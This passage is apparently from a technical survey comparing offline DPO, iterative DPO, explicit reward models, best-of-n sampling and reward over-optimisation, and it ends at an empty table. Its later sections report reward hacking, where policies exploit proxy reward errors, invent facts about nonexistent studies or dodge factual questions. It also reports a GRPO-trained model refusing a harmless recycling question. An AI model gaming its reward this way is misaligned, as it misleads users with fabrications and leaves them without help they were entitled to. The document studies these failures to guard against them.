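| Fresh data cover more kinds of answer | Save all the pairs from an on-policy run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The answers in the fixed data are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished on-policy model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
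| Offline policies are poor judges of answers | Compare each policy's accuracy on labelled pairs with its win rate | Little correlation |
| The loss misbehaves because it pushes rejected answers down | Train the policy only to imitate the winning answer | The gap remained, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

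Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the on-policy run, because the policy sees the same data at the same points in training. Shuffling the pairs lightly did no harm, but shuffling them heavily did. So pairs seem to help most when they contain answers the policy would give at that stage. The finished model's answers were better than those in the original data but far from anything the starting policy would write.

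Coverage still matters somewhat. When the policy only imitated the winning answers, shuffled data did about as well as fresh data. In the size test, larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and fresh data on two of the three datasets.

Offline policies wrote worse answers than on-policy ones, even though they were better at judging the labelled pairs. They picked the preferred answer 60% to 70% of the time, while the on-policy ones did so about 50% of the time or less. Tang and colleagues suggest that an on-policy learner never becomes good at classifying one fixed set of pairs because its data keep changing. Each update instead shifts probability between two answers it was already likely to give, which directly changes what it writes. In every run, the preferred answers in the labelled data became less likely, as Lambert warned can happen with DPO, and the drop was steepest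 in offline training.

An important flaw in the comparison is that the on-policy version had a separate preference model as well as fresh answers. That model was generally much better at judging the new answers than the policies were, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sampling and how much from the preference model.

### How much comes from the explicit model

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a "golden" reward model with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and treated it as the true reward. They used it to label the preference pairs and later to evaluate the policies, which had 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on 4,700 prompts.

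Iterative DPO used an explicit reward model that started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. It ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight answers per prompt, and added no outside preference data. Despite the data processing inequality, it beat offline DPO at both model sizes.

The team then compared the explicit reward model with the DPO policy's implicit reward. The explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking out the best and worst of a set of new answers, for every set size from 2 to 16.

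Zhang and colleagues think the implicit reward overfits. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the explicit reward comes from a last layer of about 2,000 parameters, while the implicit reward uses the language model's last layer of about 103 million. When they assigned the training labels at random, the implicit reward memorised them almost perfectly, while the explicit reward did no better than guessing. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that a preference is harder to represent in a policy than in a reward model.

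Their method, DP3O, passes the explicit model's judgements to the policy without generating any new answers:

1. Fit an explicit model to the labelled pairs.
2. Use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the preferred answer in each pair really is better.
3. Train the policy on the same pairs with DPO, but replace the label's certainty with a target of $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$, where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps.

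If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85, and training pushes the policy's implied probability back down once it passes that value. Ordinary DPO with one label per pair has no such stopping point, which was one of Hu and colleagues' criticisms of it.

Training the 2.8-billion-parameter policy took 1.55 hours with DP3O, 42% less than the 2.67 hours with iterative DPO but more than the 0.92 hours with offline DPO. DP3O also scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, with 17.6% against 15.1% for a Mistral model and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama 3.

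An experiment in the paper's appendix runs the iterative loop using only the policy's implicit reward to score answers. Together with the main results, it separates the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the explicit reward model. The figures are average win rates against the starting policy's answers and the preferred answers in the data.

| | Implicit reward only | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|
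| **Fixed answers** | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| **Fresh answers** | 66.8% | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

Fresh answers alone add 3.5 points to DPO, an explicit reward model alone adds 4.7, and using both adds 9.4. The two right-hand cells are not perfectly matched, because DP3O trained on probabilities and iterative DPO trained on winners and losers. When iterative DPO used probabilities instead, it reached 74.3%, which makes the gain from fresh answers look slightly larger.

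### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two papers disagree mainly about emphasis. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamental, but their on-policy method always included an explicit reward model. Zhang and colleagues call the explicit reward model a key factor but accept that on-policy sampling is probably part of the explanation.

Two of Tang and colleagues' tests show that better labels alone would not close the gap. In the shuffling test, an explicit model had labelled every pair, but offline training on those pairs still fell short. In the test with the finished model's answers, the 11-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, so they were as accurate as the experiment allowed, but the policy barely improved.

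Tang and colleagues' finding that accuracy doesn't predict performance is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' work, because the two groups measured different things. Tang and colleagues measured how well a policy classified the original pairs after training, while Zhang and colleagues measured how well a separate scorer judged the policy's new answers. A policy that classifies the original pairs poorly can still benefit from a scorer that judges its new answers well.

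The table above is the more useful result for a developer who refuses to train a reward model. Iterating with the implicit reward closed a little over a third of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The exact share is uncertain because the experiment used one small policy and a simulated reward, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

### When the scorer is unreliable

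On-policy training depends on the scorer more than offline training does, because the scorer's errors influence the next batch of answers as well as the current update. Zhang and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the training labels:

| Flipped labels | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

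With 45% of the labels flipped, the pairs carried almost no information, and each extra round of iterative DPO made the policy worse. The noise hurt DP3O less because an explicit reward model that is uncertain gives probabilities near 50%, which barely change the policy.

Even a capable reward model can be a poor match for the policy. In an experiment in *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training models across languages, offline and online DPO used the same outside reward model. Offline DPO improved on the baseline and kept its gain, while online DPO stayed close to the baseline throughout. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit features that the reward model overvalued. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) similarly warns that a small scorer trained only on the original labels may need updating as the policy changes. In Tang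 and colleagues' work, the preference model did become less accurate as the policy moved away from the model's training data.

Haldar and colleagues found a sharper failure in safety training. They ran GRPO against a small reward model trained on public preference data and scored each policy on the average of its safety and general ability. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.2 with GRPO and 42.7 with offline DPO. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 16.8 with GRPO and 30.3 with DPO, and after GRPO it refused to answer a harmless question about recycling.

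Haldar and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of data. They designed six variants of a new loss that can use fixed pairs, fresh answers or both. For the larger model, the variants averaged 58.3 with fixed pairs, 45.1 with fresh answers and 59.9 with both. Adding fixed pairs to the fresh answers prevented most of the damage, but the mixture scored only slightly higher than fixed pairs alone, and slightly lower for the smaller model.

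### What developers report using

Developers' reports from 2025 describe using several scoring methods together. DeepSeek's January report on R1 describes fixed rules that check answers to maths and programming problems, and reward models that score answers to general requests. Alibaba's May report on Qwen3 adds a third method, in which a language model compares an answer with a reference answer. Where no reference exists, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answer.

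In July, Moonshot AI replaced the conventional reward model with a judge when training Kimi K2 on open-ended requests. The judge is the model itself, which compares its answers in pairs against written rubrics that list what a good answer should do. Training therefore still involves scoring fresh answers.

Some developers still use DPO as one stage of a longer training process. Meta said in April 2025 that it trained its Llama 4 models with on-policy reinforcement learning and then used a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with answer quality. In November, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO first for Olmo 3, followed by reinforcement learning with automatic checks and an AI judge.

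None of these five accounts describes using a DPO policy's implicit reward to score fresh answers. All five come from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less detail, so their practice may differ.

Offline DPO remains attractive when each attempt takes a lot of computation. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching the web, where one attempt can involve many steps. To avoid the extra computation of on-policy training, it collected several attempts at each task from the starting model in a single round. It then scored the attempts, paired the best two with the worst two, and ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The agent did not learn from its own later attempts, but the method still needed a scorer to choose the pairs.

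## Choosing the best of several answers at run time

A scorer can also improve a policy's answers with no further training. The method, best-of-n sampling, has three steps:

1. Draw n answers to the same prompt from the policy.
2. Score each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

The policy's weights stay the same, so a developer can change n, swap the scorer or switch the procedure off at any time. But the policy has to generate n answers for every one that a user sees.

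### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n changes how likely each answer is to reach the user, although the weights stay the same. Suppose the policy never writes the same answer twice, and let $u$ be the share of its answers that score below a given one. That answer has n chances to appear in the sample, and it is chosen if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. With n at 4, the policy's very best answers become four times as likely and its median answer half as likely.

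The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning answers. For winners, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi\big)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the policy after selection. Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound, because real policies do repeat answers. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large n is.

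In the three-answer example from the DPO derivation, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and C has the highest reward. Best-of-4 returns C if at least one of the four draws is C, so the probabilities become 6%, 35% and 59%. The divergence is 0.56, below the bound of 0.64.

A softer rule comes close to the result of the two-stage method. It picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$ instead of always returning the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the gap between this rule and the best policy for a KL penalty of $\beta=\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the gap at n = 16 is at most 0.09. A developer with a reward model can therefore get much of the effect of reinforcement learning without running it, as long as the extra sampling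 is practical.

### What a scorer's accuracy is worth

Suppose that the scores and true qualities of a policy's answers to a prompt are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. An answer's quality is then $\rho$ times its score plus noise unrelated to the score. Selection raises the winner's score to $m_n$, the expected maximum of n normal draws, while the noise still averages zero. The expected gain in quality is

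$$\rho\,m_n.$$

Researchers usually report a scorer's pairwise accuracy instead of its correlation. For two answers, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation $\rho$, and they have the same sign with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.59, and 67% to 0.51. The gains below are in standard deviations of the policy's own answers.

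| n | Upper bound on KL divergence | Expected maximum score | Gain at 70% accuracy | Gain at 67% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 1.19 |

The 3-point difference in accuracy is the average gap that Lin and colleagues found between explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data. At n = 16 it reduces the gain by 0.14 standard deviations, and the less accurate scorer would need about 30 answers to make up the difference. Each row takes four times as much compute as the one above it and adds less. *BEACON* (2025) reduces the number of samples by starting with three answers and stopping when another no longer seems worth the compute, with a limit of 16.

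The example is optimistic in two ways. Its accuracy is for answers that one policy wrote to one prompt, which are harder to tell apart than the pairs in many benchmarks. It also assumes that the relationship between score and quality still holds among the highest scores, which is often false when n is large.

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n answers, so only the order of the scores matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, although a less accurate scorer can be better for reinforcement learning. Implicit rewards suit best-of-n because the constant that DPO cannot recover is the same for all n answers, so it does not affect their order.

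### Measured gains

The choice of scorer can greatly affect accuracy. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a Llama model with 1 billion parameters write 64 answers to each of 807 school maths questions from the GSM8K benchmark. Five explicit reward models then picked from the same answers. An older model picked a correct answer 32.8% of the time, and the other four did so between 65.8% and 71.9% of the time. The model that reached 65.8% had 0.6 billion parameters, so a good scorer can be smaller than the policy that wrote the answers.

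A reward learned from expert solutions also helps in choosing an answer. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using such a reward to choose among 16 answers beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings.

Gains are small when the answers resemble one another. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a scorer to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of a 20-billion-parameter open model. The scorer separated them well, but choosing the best of 16 answers from the open model brought only a modest improvement, probably because the 16 were very similar. In the terms of the worked example, the standard deviation was probably small, so a gain of one standard deviation was small too.

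Few studies compare implicit and explicit scorers directly on this task, and the two main ones disagree. Zhou and Li tested how often a scorer picked the answer that best fit a user's request from four options, where random choice would succeed 25% of the time. The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family succeeded 39.3% of the time and the family's DPO model 31.1%, so the explicit model's lead over chance was more than twice the DPO model's.

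*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The implicit scorer was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions. The explicit scorer was trained on the same solutions, with automatically estimated labels for each step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

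| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Best of 64, explicit scorer | Best of 64, implicit scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 9.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.6% | 52.8% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 63.2% | 68.8% | 72.2% |

The explicit scorer may have done worse because its step labels were noisy, rather than because it was explicit. Averaged over n = 4, 16 and 64, choosing answers with the implicit scorer solved 50.4% of problems, compared with 49.1% for the best public explicit scorers, which were trained on different data.

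The implicit scorer was also no longer a useful policy. It solved 45.2% of the problems by itself before DPO training and only 25.8% afterwards, probably because Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. With $\beta$ that small, training has to change the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, to make their scores differ by one point. The variant that made the best policy, at 46.6%, was the worst scorer. These results support training a network built like a policy as a dedicated scorer, but they are poor evidence that a deployed DPO policy can score its own answers.

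### Selecting without a separate reward model

A DPO policy can in principle rank its own samples by its implicit reward, but in both comparisons above, other models wrote the answers. The tests on a DPO policy's own answers, by Chen, Liu and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, gave conflicting results.

Theory also suggests that self-ranking will help little. The trained policy is already the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and soft best-of-n with the same reward multiplies it by roughly $e^{r/\lambda}$. If $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the result is close to what training with $\beta$ at 0.5 would have produced. Selection then amplifies any errors in the implicit reward, whereas a separately trained scorer may make different errors and so correct some of these.

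Scoring with two models also takes longer. When the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the answers, best-of-n with Yuan and colleagues' implicit scorer took 3.0 times as long as generation alone, compared with 2.0 times for an explicit scorer. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.22 and 1.11, because generation took most of the time. Yuan and colleagues could drop the reference model at run time with little or no loss of accuracy. Ranking answers by the Llama model's probabilities before any DPO training solved 45.8% of problems on average, compared with 39.1% for single answers and 50.4% for the full implicit reward.

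Some selection methods need no preference labels. If answers end in a number or another short result, a developer can return the most common one. In the study of rewards learned from expert solutions, ranking by reward worked best with few samples, voting improved as the number of samples grew, and votes weighted by reward did best overall. A developer can also rank answers by how certain the policy was while generating them. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that ranking by the spread of the model's next-token probabilities beat ranking by likelihood in all twelve comparisons, by modest margins. Neither voting nor certainty measures which answer people would prefer, so both methods suit maths more than advice or creative writing.

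For open-ended requests, a developer can use a general language model as a judge. In Zhou and Li's test, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, asked to rank four answers at once, picked the right one 49.3% of the time. The best explicit reward model, with 8 billion parameters, picked it 49.2% of the time. But when the researchers reworded the request twice without changing its meaning, the judge gave the same ranking for all three versions in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the reward model.

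The developer can also train a reward model after DPO, since the preference labels are still available. Zhao and Jun fitted a linear head to a frozen 2-billion-parameter model and used it to choose among eight answers from an unrelated 7-billion-parameter model. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) instead trains a scorer on the hidden representations that the policy already computes as it writes. A developer who uses DPO can therefore still use best-of-n later, but has to train the scorer that DPO had avoided.

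### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Imitation moves the extra computation from run time to training. The developer runs best-of-n on a set of prompts, then trains the policy to produce the winning answers. At run time the policy writes one answer and needs no scorer. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n answers, and they list several later methods that aim to copy the whole best-of-n distribution. That distribution gives each answer $n\,u^{n-1}$ times its original probability. The factor depends only on the answer's rank, so the scale of the reward doesn't affect it.

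Iterative DPO is closely related, but it trains on the best and worst of n answers instead of the best alone. *BEACON* applied its stopping rule to this training and needed fewer samples per prompt in later rounds.

The developer loses flexibility, because the choice of n and of scorer is now fixed in the weights and changing either means training again. The copy may also be imperfect, because a limited policy may fail to express the optimum, as in ordinary DPO.

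### Steering an answer before it is finished

Best-of-n spends most of its computation finishing answers that had already gone wrong in their first few lines. A developer can instead draw several continuations of a few words or sentences, keep the best and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this block-by-block version generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses beam search with four partial solutions, repeatedly extending each in several ways and keeping the four that score highest.

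Selecting text in very short blocks can make it incoherent. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge candidate words one at a time for stereotypes and fluency. The candidates take almost no extra computation to generate, because a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next words at once. But with small open models the sentences lost coherence, and the fluency score fell as low as 0.14 out of 1. The test used only ten prompts, with twenty words generated for each, so it suggests a risk but is too small to measure it well.

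Unfinished text is hard to score because explicit reward models are trained on people's judgements of whole answers, so their scores for partial ones may mean little. A more useful score is the Q-value, the reward that the finished answer is likely to earn. One way to estimate it is to complete each partial solution many times and count the successes. Labelling one ten-step solution this way, with eight completions per step, takes 80 extra solutions. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, this approach used about 39 times as much computation as training an implicit scorer on whole solutions.

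The implicit reward has an advantage here because it can score unfinished answers. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of its token scores has the same form as $q^*$, the Q-value for single tokens that a DPO policy has to fit. This Q-value is an average of the final scores over all the ways the reference policy might finish the answer, tilted towards the higher scores, so it lies between the plain average and the highest score. In the earlier maths example, the algebraic opening's value of 1.43 lies between the average of 1 and the highest score of 2. *AgentRM* (2025) uses the same property to score single actions in multi-step tasks, after training only on how much progress whole attempts made.

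The guarantee applies to the learned reward, not the true one. The learned reward is fitted only to labelled answers, but the running total averages over every possible ending, so errors on unlabelled endings affect the partial scores. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that ordinary training leaves the scores of single steps poorly determined. On ProcessBench, a public benchmark for finding faulty steps, Yuan and colleagues' method scored 25.4 out of 100 when it used only the tokens of the current step, and 23.8 when it used the running total.

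Choosing is easier for a robot trained with IPL, because its network is already a Q-function. The robot can draw several movements and take the one with the highest Q-value, without a reference policy or knowledge of the next state. An explicit reward model could not do this by itself. In the example of the arm and the can, the reach gets a reward of 0, the same as a useless movement, but its Q-value is 0.81 because the lift follows.

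## What happens when errors in the reward are optimised

The main argument against an explicit reward model is that every use of it also exploits its errors. Labelling new data with the model copies those errors into the data. Best-of-n sampling may pick the answer the model overrates most, and reinforcement learning searches for such answers over thousands of updates. If the search goes far enough, the model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

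An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimisation can make a rare error common. A policy gives two ordinary answers a probability of 49% each and a flawed third answer 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, because it overrates a feature that only the third answer has. It looks accurate because it correctly ranks the two ordinary answers, which make up 98% of what the policy writes. The table shows the best policy for this reward model as the KL penalty gets weaker.

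| KL penalty $\beta$ | Share of the flawed answer | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

True quality improves at first because probability moves from the second answer to the first. It then falls as probability moves to the flawed answer, but the learned score rises throughout.

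### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Measuring this effect with people is expensive, because it takes a lot of labels to detect small changes in quality at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

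The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

$R$ is measured relative to the starting policy's score. $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ is how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $b$ is unrelated to the KL penalty $\beta$.) If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and falls back to zero at $d = 4$. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, which requires sampling about 150 answers per prompt.

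The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They link the formula's two numbers to two kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy's scores makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy predicts, which lowers $a$. Simple noise would never make quality fall, and they attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to extremely long ones.

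The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed almost the same as the proxy grew, and $b$ fell smoothly. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, and the researchers found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Like early stopping, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

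### What later work confirmed and revised

These experiments used GPT-3 models and labels without noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models, including when 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the missing formula for labels. They treat the quality of possible answers as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain in true quality is at most

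$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The developer should therefore let $K$ grow in step with the logarithm of the number of labels. Beyond that point, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Labels also have steeply diminishing returns. To double the ceiling that they set, a developer has to raise the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

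The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The evidence is therefore stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The experiments approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy.

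With a KL penalty, quality may level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy score was not matched by the gold score, but the gold score had fallen by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They credit the KL penalty for the plateau, which fits the earlier finding that the penalty works like early stopping. Training the proxy on more labels reduced the unmatched share, which under best-of-64 sampling was 42% with 5,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000.

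Each policy learned to produce whatever its proxy overrated. One proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training. The other proxy favoured answers that explained how to look something up, and policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% to 21% before training.

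Collecting fresh labels during training may help less than the 2022 formulas predict. If a developer splits training into $k$ rounds and fits a new reward model in each, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$, assuming $a$ and $b$ stay constant. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a larger expert model supplied new scores for each round. These updates corrected the proxy, but the policy over-optimised the corrected version within 200 training steps each time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was more robust.

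### DPO over-optimises too

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without an explicit reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

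For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the result supports the general shape more than the formula itself.

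Length explains only part of the decline. DPO policies tend to write longer and longer answers, and the smaller models relied on length most. But the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised with a length penalty in the training loss.

### Why the training pairs don't prevent it

In Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, a policy can minimise DPO's loss while mostly giving an answer outside the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show that conflicting labels have the same effect. If one person prefers the first of two answers and another prefers the second, the loss is lowest whenever training leaves the ratio of the answers' probabilities unchanged, however much probability goes to a third answer.

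*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that even when labellers agree, the preferred answers can become almost as unlikely as the rejected ones if each answer appears in only one pair. Changing $\beta$ affects only how fast training reaches such a policy.

They also analyse a simple language model that has one probability for each word and ignores word order. Suppose people prefer "a clear summary" to "a long summary". The words "a" and "summary" appear in both, so training raises only "clear" and lowers only "long". The model soon gives "clear clear clear" a higher probability than "a clear summary". Real language models take context into account, but Razin and colleagues found a similar dependence on particular words in implicit rewards.

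An explicit reward model can be just as wrong about answers outside its data, but a developer can test it before training a policy on it. The KL penalty still applies to the answers the policy generates during reinforcement learning. Offline DPO has no separate reward model, so any errors in its implicit reward are in the policy from the start.

### What a developer can see

With an explicit reward model, a developer can watch the proxy score rise during training and regularly ask people to judge a sample of new answers. If the score rises but people see no improvement, the reward model is probably at fault. If neither improves, the problem is more likely in the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues turn this comparison into a single number:

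$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}},$$

with both gains in standard deviations. If the proxy score rises by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.6, the result is 0.4. In one of their runs, this number grew from 0.07 after 50 training steps to 0.39 after 600.

A reward-free method has no separate score to compare with people's judgements, and its own measurements are poor substitutes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the quality of the policy's answers. The average implicit reward of a DPO policy's own answers equals, by definition, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so it rises as the policy moves away from the reference, whether or not the answers improve.

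People can still judge a DPO policy's answers and notice that they are getting worse. Detecting over-optimisation requires fresh judgements with or without an explicit reward model, because a proxy score can keep rising after quality has peaked. The explicit model mainly helps to find the cause.

### Remedies that use a reward model

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data, and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five models score an answer 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first rule takes the average, 1.4. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, 1. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which gives 1.08 if the multiplier is 0.5.

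With best-of-n, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 answers per prompt, but plain averaging over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the two cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

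Ensembles take more memory and computing time, and they don't always help. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two scores from reward models built on different model families. Judges preferred this policy to the starting model 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on one reward model. A length penalty also did worse, at 60.4%. Random checks raised the win rate to 71.4%, with the gold model scoring 20% of the answers during training and penalising those that the proxy had greatly overrated. Checking 2% of answers with penalties ten times larger gave only 67.2%.

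Fisch and colleagues fit an explicit reward model to the labels, then train the policy offline until the difference between its implicit rewards for two answers matches the difference between the explicit scores. The explicit scores are finite, so training has a point at which to stop. The DP3O method of Zhang and colleagues uses an explicit model in a similar way. In the version with several reward models, the policy matches whichever model is closest to its current implicit reward, and is penalised for moving away from the reference policy.

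One study compared policies trained on explicit reward scores with DPO and IPO, using sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. Five reward models were trained on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won no more than half the time, the policies trained on explicit scores beat DPO and IPO, and using several reward models generally worked best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best. The gain was small on ordinary helpfulness data, where the policy trained with several reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

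### Remedies that do not

A developer can also change the DPO loss. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that DPO's built-in restraint approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to its starting point. They weight each pair by how likely the current policy is to write both answers, relative to the reference policy. If the preferred answer is now half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the pair gets a weight of 0.05. They cap the weights so that a few pairs don't dominate. As the policy moves away from the data, most weights shrink and training slows.

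The first experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write summaries, with a gold reward model as the judge. With $\beta$ at 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower KL divergence. The next experiments used general dialogue data. The table shows how often each policy beat the preferred answers in an Anthropic dataset, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged both.

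| Method | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
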